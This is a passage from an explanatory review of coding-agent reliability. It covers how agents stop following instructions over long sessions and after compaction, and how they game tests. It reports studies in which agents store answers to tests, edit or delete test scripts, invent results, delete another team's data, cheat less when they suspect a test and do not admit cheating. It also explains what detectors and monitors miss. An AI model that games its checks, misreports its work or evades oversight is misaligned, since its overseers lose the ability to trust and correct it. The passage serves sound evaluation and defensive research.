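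9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 9 × 0.562 ≈ 5.06

which is a compliance rate of 5.06 / 6.06, or about 83%. The same ten functions would take an agent that started at 50% down to 36%.

The figure averages over tasks that behaved very differently, so extending it as a smooth curve to predict compliance at the fortieth function would be a mistake. On the analytics page, each function multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.831, which would lower a 90% compliance rate to about 59% after ten functions. On the sidebar, the multiplier was 0.955, which would lower it to 85%. The third long task, adding a login system, showed no detectable overall trend because compliance fell early and later recovered.

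Even within a task, the kind of code the agent wrote changed as the session went on. For the analytics page, compliance in files that define reusable parts of the interface fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% and then 14%, while compliance in files that define whole pages stayed high. The agent wrote more page code late in sessions, which accounts for some of the apparent recovery in compliance.

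About two thirds of the sessions with the instruction had at least one omission, and in half of those the first came by the fourth function. An agent that omitted the comment at random one time in six, with no decline over the session, would also slip by the fourth function about half the time, so this timing alone doesn't show rapid forgetting. After the first omission, agents still added the comment to 55% of functions, so they were applying the rule inconsistently but hadn't lost it.

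McMillan found the decline in an exploratory analysis, so he asks for an independent replication before anyone relies on it. The change was in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase. "Drift" is a reasonable word for the average decline, but not for the omissions at the start. All the sessions ran from a single prompt with no further user messages, so they provide little evidence about a working day with dozens of exchanges.

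*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found a similar pattern over more exchanges with a chatbot that guided people through personal reflection and had a limit on the length of its replies. Early in a session, 82% of replies kept to the limit, compared with 62% after the fifteenth turn. But the conversations also became more demanding, so the length of the session may not be the only cause.

### Rules that disappear from the context

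Agents can stop following an instruction much more abruptly after compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until they told it to. Before compaction, the agent never deleted anything without approval. After compaction, when the only new message was a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30% of sessions.

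Summaries are especially likely to omit rules about how to work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) looked at 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real sessions. Compaction lost 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but obeying a rule like "don't touch the tax report" leaves nothing in the code to recover it from.

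Repeated compaction makes this worse. In *Governance Decay* (2026), violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. They depended on which model wrote the summary, not on which model then acted on it. A series of deletions causes the violations, although a plot of them against session length would look like gradual drift.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separated the two explanations. Agents stayed within their limits in every run where the context included those limits, whether it was full or shortened. When the shortened context omitted the limits, agents crossed them in 87% of runs. "Drift" is a poor name for this, because the agent can no longer read the rule it is breaking. Even a rule in the instruction file is safe only if the harness reloads the file after compacting the context.

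### Rules that lose to something else

Many developers suspect that agents copy the surrounding code instead of following the written rule. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) names this as one of two main reasons for violations, but its examples come from exploratory conversations with an agent, not a controlled test.

With current models, the more common problem seems to be that agents follow standing instructions that are out of date. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote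 existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to companies training models to rank instructions above text that arrives through a tool, so that a malicious web page can't take control of the agent. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives through a file-reading tool. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instructions giving the existing code precedence, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and stopped rewriting it.

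This matters because developers rarely update these files. After Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file in its repository still had instructions for agents to write for version 18 for another 13 days. An agent that followed them would have written code for the wrong version.

Claude Code still sometimes followed local patterns instead of the file. When the two conflicted over how to represent amounts of money or where to keep configuration, it followed the file less than half the time. The invoicing firm handles money throughout its code, so it can't assume that Claude Code will follow a written rule about how to represent it.

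Agents can also stop following a rule when it conflicts with another value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models an instruction file with a rule that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security. One rule required the agent to write the passwords of test accounts directly into the code. Each run had 12 requests. In half the experiments, the files also had comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical problem.

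The comments worked best when they appealed to security or privacy. When a rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth request. When the rule favoured privacy over usefulness, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke it, regardless of the comments, but comments did lead Grok Code Fast 1 to export personal data that the rule required it to anonymise. Haiku rarely broke any rule without such comments.

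This does not necessarily contradict Xu and Wu, even though comments in code also reach the model through a tool. Xu and Wu's code only differed from the file and contained no argument against it. Saebo and colleagues used comments that gave reasons, some of them legal, for breaking rules that many programmers would also question, and they tested older and smaller models.

These results come closest to the everyday meaning of "drift", because violations rose from request to request. Length can't be the whole cause, though. The agent had also read far more arguments by the ninth request than at the first, so "persuasion" might be a better word. The codebases were small, and each experiment had only ten runs per model. All the rules involved safety in some way, so it is unclear whether an agent would give up an ordinary style rule as easily.

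### A change in the agent's manner

After a long coding session, a model may also talk differently. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CONTEXTECHO*, using 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions. At several points in a session, they copied the context, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For example, they asked for the model's favourite programming language. A model might answer "Python" after the real session but say it had no preference after meaningless filler text of the same length.

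A second model scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched the usual manner of an assistant. In the most thoroughly tested session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. In the wider set of sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction barely affected it. Parts of an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the models seem to be responding to being in the middle of coding work rather than gradually drifting over hours.

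The size of the change is uncertain. Across all sessions with one current model, Claude Sonnet 5, the average change was only 0.165 points, and scores from five scoring models differed even on its direction. Their rankings of which models changed most were largely the same. Later tests found a large change in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

A friendlier tone does little harm in itself, but it can come with a failure to follow formatting instructions. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models in the main test broke the format more often after the real session than after the filler. This would matter to a developer whose program reads the agent's replies. Newer models often passed such tests.

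In nearly all models, a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the desired format restored its usual manner. An exchange with the same structure but no role reminder restored other formats just as well, so any brief interruption may be enough. These experiments showed no sign that a change of manner makes the code worse.

### From reminders to enforcement

When an agent neglects a rule that is in its context, the simplest remedy is to repeat the rule at the right moment. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that adds short reminders just before the agent is likely to go wrong, for example when it is about to finish without running the tests. The harness limits how often it repeats each reminder, so that an agent with a good reason to ignore one doesn't get stuck in a loop. Its developers found that models complied more when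 the reminder was a user message than when it was part of the system instructions, but give no figures.

In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested reminders on 200 programming tasks with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model far smaller than those in commercial agents. Reminders reduced all four kinds of error the researchers counted, including edits outside the scope of the task. The team then trained the model to behave as if it had received reminders, and its errors without reminders fell from 446 to 222. *Governance Decay* reports that keeping rules that compaction might delete outside the part that the harness summarises reduced violations to zero under every compaction method tested.

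The model can still ignore a reminder, but a hook can enforce the rule. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a set point, such as before each command or file edit, and it can block the action. The invoicing firm could write one that rejects any change to its existing test files, and the rule would hold however long the session lasted. A linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns, can enforce many style rules in a similar way. It usually runs after the edit, and the agent then fixes any violations.

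Writing such checks by hand takes time, but Sharma's ContextCov generates them from the instruction file. For rules about commands, it places a small program in front of tools such as npm (which installs and runs JavaScript code) to block forbidden uses. For rules about code, it searches the structure of each file. For rules about architecture, it maps which parts of the project depend on which others and looks for forbidden links. Each violation produces a message that names the rule, so the agent can try again.

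Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug fixes from 12 Python projects. With the instruction file alone, 67.0% of the finished changes broke no rule that the checks could detect, compared with 88.3% with ContextCov. When Claude Opus 4.5 instead reviewed each change against the file and sent back comments, the figure was only 50.3%. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs with ContextCov, 172 compared with 159, but took about 30% longer.

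Part of the gain in compliance comes from the test's design, because the same checks both guided the agent and graded it. Agents in the other two arrangements didn't see those checks before grading. People examined 384 of the violations that ContextCov had flagged in existing code and found that about one in six was a false alarm. Some of these false alarms result from a deliberate choice to interpret unclear rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm", which names one package manager, becomes a ban on three others throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma also had a model write the instruction files from each project's documentation, and those rules may be easier to check than the ones developers write themselves.

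Active enforcement seems to help most with rules about how the agent works. In *ZORO* (2026), a system that elaborated the rules and enforced them during the session raised compliance with such rules from 35% to 87%, and with rules about the code itself from 59% to 75%. The difference may arise because an agent can learn a naming convention by reading the project, but can't learn that way that it should write a plan first.

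Some rules leave no trace in the finished files but are easy to enforce while the agent works. Voria and colleagues could not tell from a commit whether an agent had run the linter, but a harness can record the command. Rules that require judgement are harder to enforce. Microsoft's instruction file for its VS Code editor forbids one component from using another's stored settings as a shortcut, and a pattern search cannot reliably tell which settings belong to which component. ContextCov has a model assess such rules and issues only a warning, since the model may be wrong. Rules such as "keep the design simple" or "ask before making a large change" are also difficult, because someone has to decide what counts as simple or large.

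The invoicing firm could therefore move the rules that a program can check out of its instruction file. A hook should block edits to tests, a linter should enforce naming conventions, and a check at the end of the loop should confirm that the agent has run the tests. That should leave a short list of rules that need judgement, and a reviewer would have to check every pull request against them.

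## How agents pass tests without building what was asked

Suppose the invoicing agent reports that all 40 tests pass, and the developer reruns them and gets the same result. The exporter may still fail on a name with a comma, or it may only recognise the test invoices and return the expected files.

A test shortcut is a change that makes tests pass without meeting the requirement they are meant to check, such as writing an exporter that works only on the invoices used in the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking because companies often train models by rewarding them for passing tests. They use the term loosely and sometimes apply it to honest but unfinished work.

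### Why tests can only stand in for a requirement

The firm wants the export to work for any invoice. Even if an invoice had only ten fields with 100 possible values each, there would be 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible invoices, and 40 tests would check a few dozen of them. The developer has to assume that the program handles the rest the same way. That assumption is fairly safe if whoever wrote the program was trying to solve the general problem, but the tests can't enforce it.

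In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, argue that every automated check is only a proxy for what the user wants. Users often can't list all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. The researchers also think no single kind of check is good enough. Tests use few resources and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model acting as a judge can consider more, but a model trained to satisfy it learns to exploit its weaknesses. Human experts judge well but can't work at the scale training requires.

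Tests can also reject correct code. One task that the Qwen team examined had the instruction "Code to delete a dataset" and a test that expected a message containing a spelling mistake, so an agent that spelled the message correctly would fail. A model trained on such a task could earn a reward only by matching the mistake.

### How training rewards shortcuts

In reinforcement learning, a company gives the model a programming task, lets it make many attempts and runs tests on each result. The company then adjusts the model so that the steps in passing attempts become more likely. Suppose ten of 100 attempts solve the task, five pass the tests with a shortcut and 85 fail. The adjustment makes the steps in all 15 passing attempts more likely, because it depends only on the test results. If the same shortcut works on many tasks while each real solution works on only one, the model may learn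 the shortcut faster.

The most direct evidence for this comes from an experiment in *The Verification Horizon*. The Qwen team trained the model Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs, once with test results as the reward and once with an added monitor. The monitor read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward if the agent had, for example, looked up the original fix. The table shows the averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

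| Share of attempts | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flag | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained on tests alone passed almost eight points more in total than the model trained with the monitor. But as the tests-only model's training went on, a growing share of its passes involved flagged behaviour, and its unflagged passes fell sharply late in the run. Some of the monitor-trained model's 20-point gain in unflagged passes could be shortcuts the monitor missed, because the same monitor was used both in training and to count the results.

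Comparisons between finished models also suggest that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as tracing a fault through server logs or making a program faster. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The two models started from the same pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The difference appeared in all four families of task.

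Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining. The smallest rates are also hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. Each family had ten instances of six steps, so one shortcut would be about 1.7% of the steps, yet Thaman reports 0.4% for V3 in one family. This discrepancy makes little difference to a gap of 13 points.

Among OpenAI's models, the rate of shortcuts rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lead models to take shortcuts, at least on easy tasks.

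Shortcuts became more common again when Thaman made the tasks harder. The new versions had 2 to 10 times as much data and tighter limits on time and memory, but the available shortcuts were unchanged. Runs that succeeded without shortcuts took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The shortcut rate rose for all 13 models, to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 19.6% for o3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 alone could be chance, but all 13 rates are very unlikely to have risen by chance. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, shortcuts became much more common once the chain reached a fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. An agent that has been stuck on the last nine invoicing tests for an hour is therefore more likely to take a shortcut than one that has just passed the first 31.

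Agents also cheat less when they have fewer opportunities. Restricting which files they could reach and checking their steps more strictly cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how many tasks they completed.

Asking agents not to cheat has done little to stop them in tests. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents received machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut and took it in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often recognised that a shortcut was invalid and submitted it anyway, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports a similar result from METR in 2025. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's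 designer probably intended.

### What shortcuts look like

To find out which shortcuts agents use, the Qwen team had an automated reviewer read the records of Qwen-Turbo's attempts at its training tasks. The reviewer looked for seven kinds of behaviour, and an attempt could show more than one. The pass rate across all attempts was 60.0%.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
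|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch around guesses about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fetching a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

An agent that alters a test changes what counts as correct. In the invoicing project, it might edit the expected file so that a wrong total matches, or mark a failing test to be skipped. It could also leave the tests unchanged and edit the settings that control which ones run. The hook that protects the firm's test files would block the edit to the expected file if that file is on its list, but it might not block the change to the settings.

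An agent can fit its code to the visible tests without changing any test file. The exporter might have a special branch for the three invoices in one test and no general method for the rest. A subtler problem occurs when the agent decides what to keep in its patch by guessing what the final check will run, rather than by considering what the user needs, as it should. In one attempt, an agent wondered whether to restore a test file because the grader might have replaced it anyway.

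When an agent fetches a known solution instead of writing one, the user still gets code that works, but a benchmark no longer measures whether the agent can write the fix. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution. High retrieval rates on public bugs are poor evidence about the risk to the invoicing firm, because nobody has published an exporter for its private application.

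Only the two kinds of outside lookup correlated with a higher pass rate, and all the correlations were weak, between −0.11 and 0.05. Altering tests correlated with more failures, probably in part because the Qwen team had already blocked some of the easy shortcuts. Agents may also turn to shortcuts when they are failing to solve a task honestly, and such tasks may be hard to cheat on too.

The reviewer also used broad categories, so the 30% in the top row is not a rate of cheating. In one of its examples of altered tests, an agent instructed not to modify the tests added a new test file to reproduce a bug. Many programmers would do the same and delete the file afterwards. In another example, an agent changed how a date library converts weeks into months because the tests expected calendar months. That could be overfitting, or it could be a reasonable way to learn what the library should do.

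In long tasks, agents can also skip required steps and invent the results. This was the most common kind of shortcut in Thaman's benchmark, at 31% of the total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, submitted plausible accuracy figures for a model it had never trained, and its reasoning described this as prioritising a valid submission in the time available. Where models showed their reasoning, 72% of shortcuts came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient.

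### What SpecBench measured

Even without tricks, a program can pass every test of its parts and still not work as a whole. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often this happens. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete program from a written specification. The programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which check features one at a time, and 93 held-out tests, which mostly check whether the features work together.

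The benchmark's main measure is the gap

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. If the invoicing exporter passed all 40 visible tests and seven of ten held-out ones, Δ would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small Δ is good news only if the visible score is high.

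The researchers ran GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi-K2.5, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. In each of the roughly 2,000 runs, a search program called the agent repeatedly, usually for two to four hours, and chose which version of the code to develop further. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

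Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores averaged 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one.

Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues measured program size by the number of lines in a reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, or about 8 points for every doubling. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

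The trend is real, but size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a developer can't use the formula to predict the gap for a particular project. The researchers think size matters because the number of connections between features grows faster than the number of features. Going from 10 features to 40 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 780, while a suite that tests features one at a time becomes only four times as long.

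Zhao and colleagues examined several programs in detail. The table includes two C compilers from the same run and Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside SpecBench.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
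| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. Codex submitted a 2,900-line compiler that instead looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a stored table, without translating anything. Codex had obtained those outputs by running the test programs through an ordinary compiler.

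Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The search program chose the table instead because it scored 97% on the visible tests, while the compiler scored only 53%. A developer would much rather have had the compiler, which passed 43% of the held-out tests and which they could have kept improving.

Searches like this can turn a rare shortcut into a likely one. Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts are shortcuts that pass every visible test, and its honest attempts always miss a few. A search that makes 30 independent attempts and keeps the one with the highest score ends up with a shortcut with probability

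1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

although the agent behaved honestly 98% of the time. In practice, each attempt in a search usually builds on an earlier one, so the true figure could be higher or lower. SpecBench's agents did not grow out of the problem when they had more steps. The typical gap never disappeared, and the gaps of the worst runs often grew.

The same team saw a steeper rise in an earlier study, included as an appendix. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 steps speeding up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The researchers compared the share of pieces that ran faster in isolation with the share that sped up the training of a whole model. The difference was 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and 57.8 after 100. They count every improvement that didn't speed up training as reward hacking, which is too harsh. If a piece of code takes up 5% of the training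 time, making it twice as fast saves only 2.5% of the total, and ordinary variation between runs could hide that.

**The database with isolated features.** SQL is a language for asking questions of a database. A single query can join two tables, group the results and keep only some of the groups. In the SQL task, agents often wrote separate code for each operation, and each piece passed its own tests. One held-out query joined employees to their departments, grouped them by a column from the joined table and filtered the groups. It failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added. In the invoicing firm's exporter, a discount and a foreign currency might each work alone, but an invoice with both could have the wrong total.

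### What more visible tests changed

Zhao and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which is to show the agent tests that combine features. They first added some combined tests to the visible suite, then added ones about as hard as the held-out tests. They measured the result against the same held-out suite throughout.

Adding combined tests cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but more visible tests widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that richer tests help an agent that can build the combined features but has had no reason to, and that they can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard. Many parts of the compiler depend on one another, so code that satisfies one extra test can break something else.

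This explanation is plausible, but the SQL result is less impressive than it looks. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so a fall of 26 points in a single run would mean about three more passes. A wider gap can also come from passing more of the visible tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean worse software. The invoicing developer should still write a test for an invoice with both a discount and a foreign currency, but passing it wouldn't show that every other combination works.

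A large test suite can miss a whole category of requirement, as happened with Claude's C Compiler, which is 186,000 lines long. Its developer tested it on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all. But it failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests, nearly all of them among the 61 that checked whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. It passed over 97% of the tests that used valid programs combining several features. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejects invalid ones.

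### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but their inspection of the programs suggests that most of it isn't deliberate. They sorted the results into genuine solutions, isolated features, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare, while isolated features and missed edge cases were common, especially among weaker models. They also write that the SQL agent was not deliberately hacking.

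A rough calculation supports this. Suppose one run in 20 had a 97-point gap, like the compiler with stored answers. That rate is probably too high if exploits are rare, but those runs would still add only about 5 points to the average gap (0.05 × 97). Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points, so about 40 points would have to come from something else.

Some gap is also likely even when an agent doesn't game the tests. Suppose its first draft fails 15% of the visible tests and 15% of the held-out ones. The agent sees and repairs the visible failures but never sees the others. If its repairs don't fix any held-out failures, the program ends up passing 100% of the visible tests and 85% of the held-out ones, a gap of 15 points. Human programmers would produce such a gap too, but SpecBench provides no human comparison apart from a reference solution for each task, which the researchers know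 passes both suites.

The researchers say that the held-out tests for the compiler task only combine features and add no requirements to those in the specification and the visible tests. Yet 61 of the 299 held-out tests check for error messages, which the visible tests don't cover. An agent that built a perfect compiler for valid programs but ignored invalid ones could have a gap of up to 20 points. It would have misread the specification or left the work unfinished, which it would be odd to call hacking.

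The SQL database counts as reward hacking under the definition used in the technical literature, where a system improves its score on a proxy without a matching improvement in what the proxy stands for. This definition doesn't require intent. The specification told the agents that users would combine the features, so an agent that stopped once the separate tests passed left out something it had been asked for.

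Stored answers and isolated features need different remedies. Penalising dishonest behaviour in training, as the Qwen team did, should reduce stored answers but would probably do little for isolated features, since the agent that writes them isn't doing anything suspicious. Isolated features are also harder for a developer to spot in review than a table of answers, because separate functions for joining and grouping look like ordinary code.

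### Whether newer models take fewer shortcuts

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat less, but estimates vary greatly between tests. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more of Gray Swan's figures. In November, peralice (2026) gave early results from an unfinished benchmark of "honeypots", environments that tempt an agent to cheat, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, which 茄子 (2026) reported in detail in *最新安全评估报告*.

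| Test (2026) | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Honeypots, November | Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 30% |
| AI Security Institute, July | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |

None of these figures measures how often agents take test shortcuts in ordinary programming. Gray Swan also counts agents that reach a goal in a harmful way. In one of its scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still using. The AI Security Institute counted searching the internet for answers and attacking systems outside the task. Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on one test and about 30% on another, so a model's rate is hard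 to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

The difference between companies in Gray Swan's test is far too large to be an accident. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. This is a sharp change for OpenAI. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard harness. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, so METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The cheating made it almost impossible to measure what the model could do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can handle, measured by how long they would take a person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

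Progress was less steady before that. In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. These differences could easily be due to chance. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated at least once and that most did not admit it when asked.

Newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, compared with 57% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only to 53%. If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, its scores on such tests will make it look better behaved than it is. The post describes its findings as very tentative and based on a few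 days' work. It also reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes misstated which numbers its own code used, and that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

Rogero's review finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat less. Cursor's study and the ImpossibleBench paper, which uses tasks that no honest solution can pass, both found that more capable models generally cheated more. The exceptions were GPT models in Cursor's study and Claude models in ImpossibleBench. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models on SpecBench. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of SpecBench's gap comes from incomplete engineering, which a more capable model should reduce, whereas ImpossibleBench counts only cheating.

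Few developers use agents in environments designed to encourage cheating, so records of ordinary use are a useful comparison. Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. A team that runs 50 sessions a day would have about one severe case a day if its agents and tasks resemble those in the study.

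## How test shortcuts are caught, and what passing tests leave open

The invoicing developer now has a pull request and 40 passing tests. To find out whether the agent took a shortcut, the developer can run tests the agent never saw, set an alert for changes to test files, ask a second model to judge the work, or read the code. Each check uses different evidence.

| Check | What it receives | What it flags | What it misses |
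|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The finished program | Code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones | Shortcuts that happen to pass both; it also can't tell cheating from an honest mistake |
| Test-file alert | The list of changed files | Any edit or deletion of a test file | Stored answers and special cases in the program itself |
| Judge model | The final code, or a record of the whole session | Code or actions that look like cheating | Unfamiliar tricks, and honest code that doesn't work |
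| Human reading | The changes, plus what the reader knows about the project | Wrong behaviour, damage to other code, poor style | Whatever the reader lacks the time or knowledge to notice |

The test-file alert is the simplest of these, but it misses shortcuts that leave the tests unchanged. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts at contest problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random shortcut above a random honest attempt at the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A "test file edited" flag scored 0.92 when the agent could edit the tests, but exactly 0.5 when the tests were read-only, because the agent then had to put its shortcuts in the solution.

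Making the tests read-only still seems worthwhile. When the researchers removed the wording that encouraged shortcuts, the model took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts with editable tests and 0.9% with read-only tests. The problem sets and prompts also differed, so read-only access may not explain the whole difference.

### EvilGenie's three detectors

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three automated checks with human review on the same submissions. The agents worked on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, the visible test cases and a script to run them, and it could edit all four files. The researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

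The main comparison covered Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct answers. The table shows the results on the other 145.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
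| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers to test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited the test script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A heuristic solution works for many of the test cases without solving the general problem. For example, a program might return zero for every large input because zero is usually the correct answer. The researchers call this misaligned but don't count it as reward hacking.

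**Held-out tests** flagged 14 submissions across all 154 problems because they passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The researchers read these submissions and found seven cases of reward hacking, three heuristic solutions and four honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test. Three other heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones.

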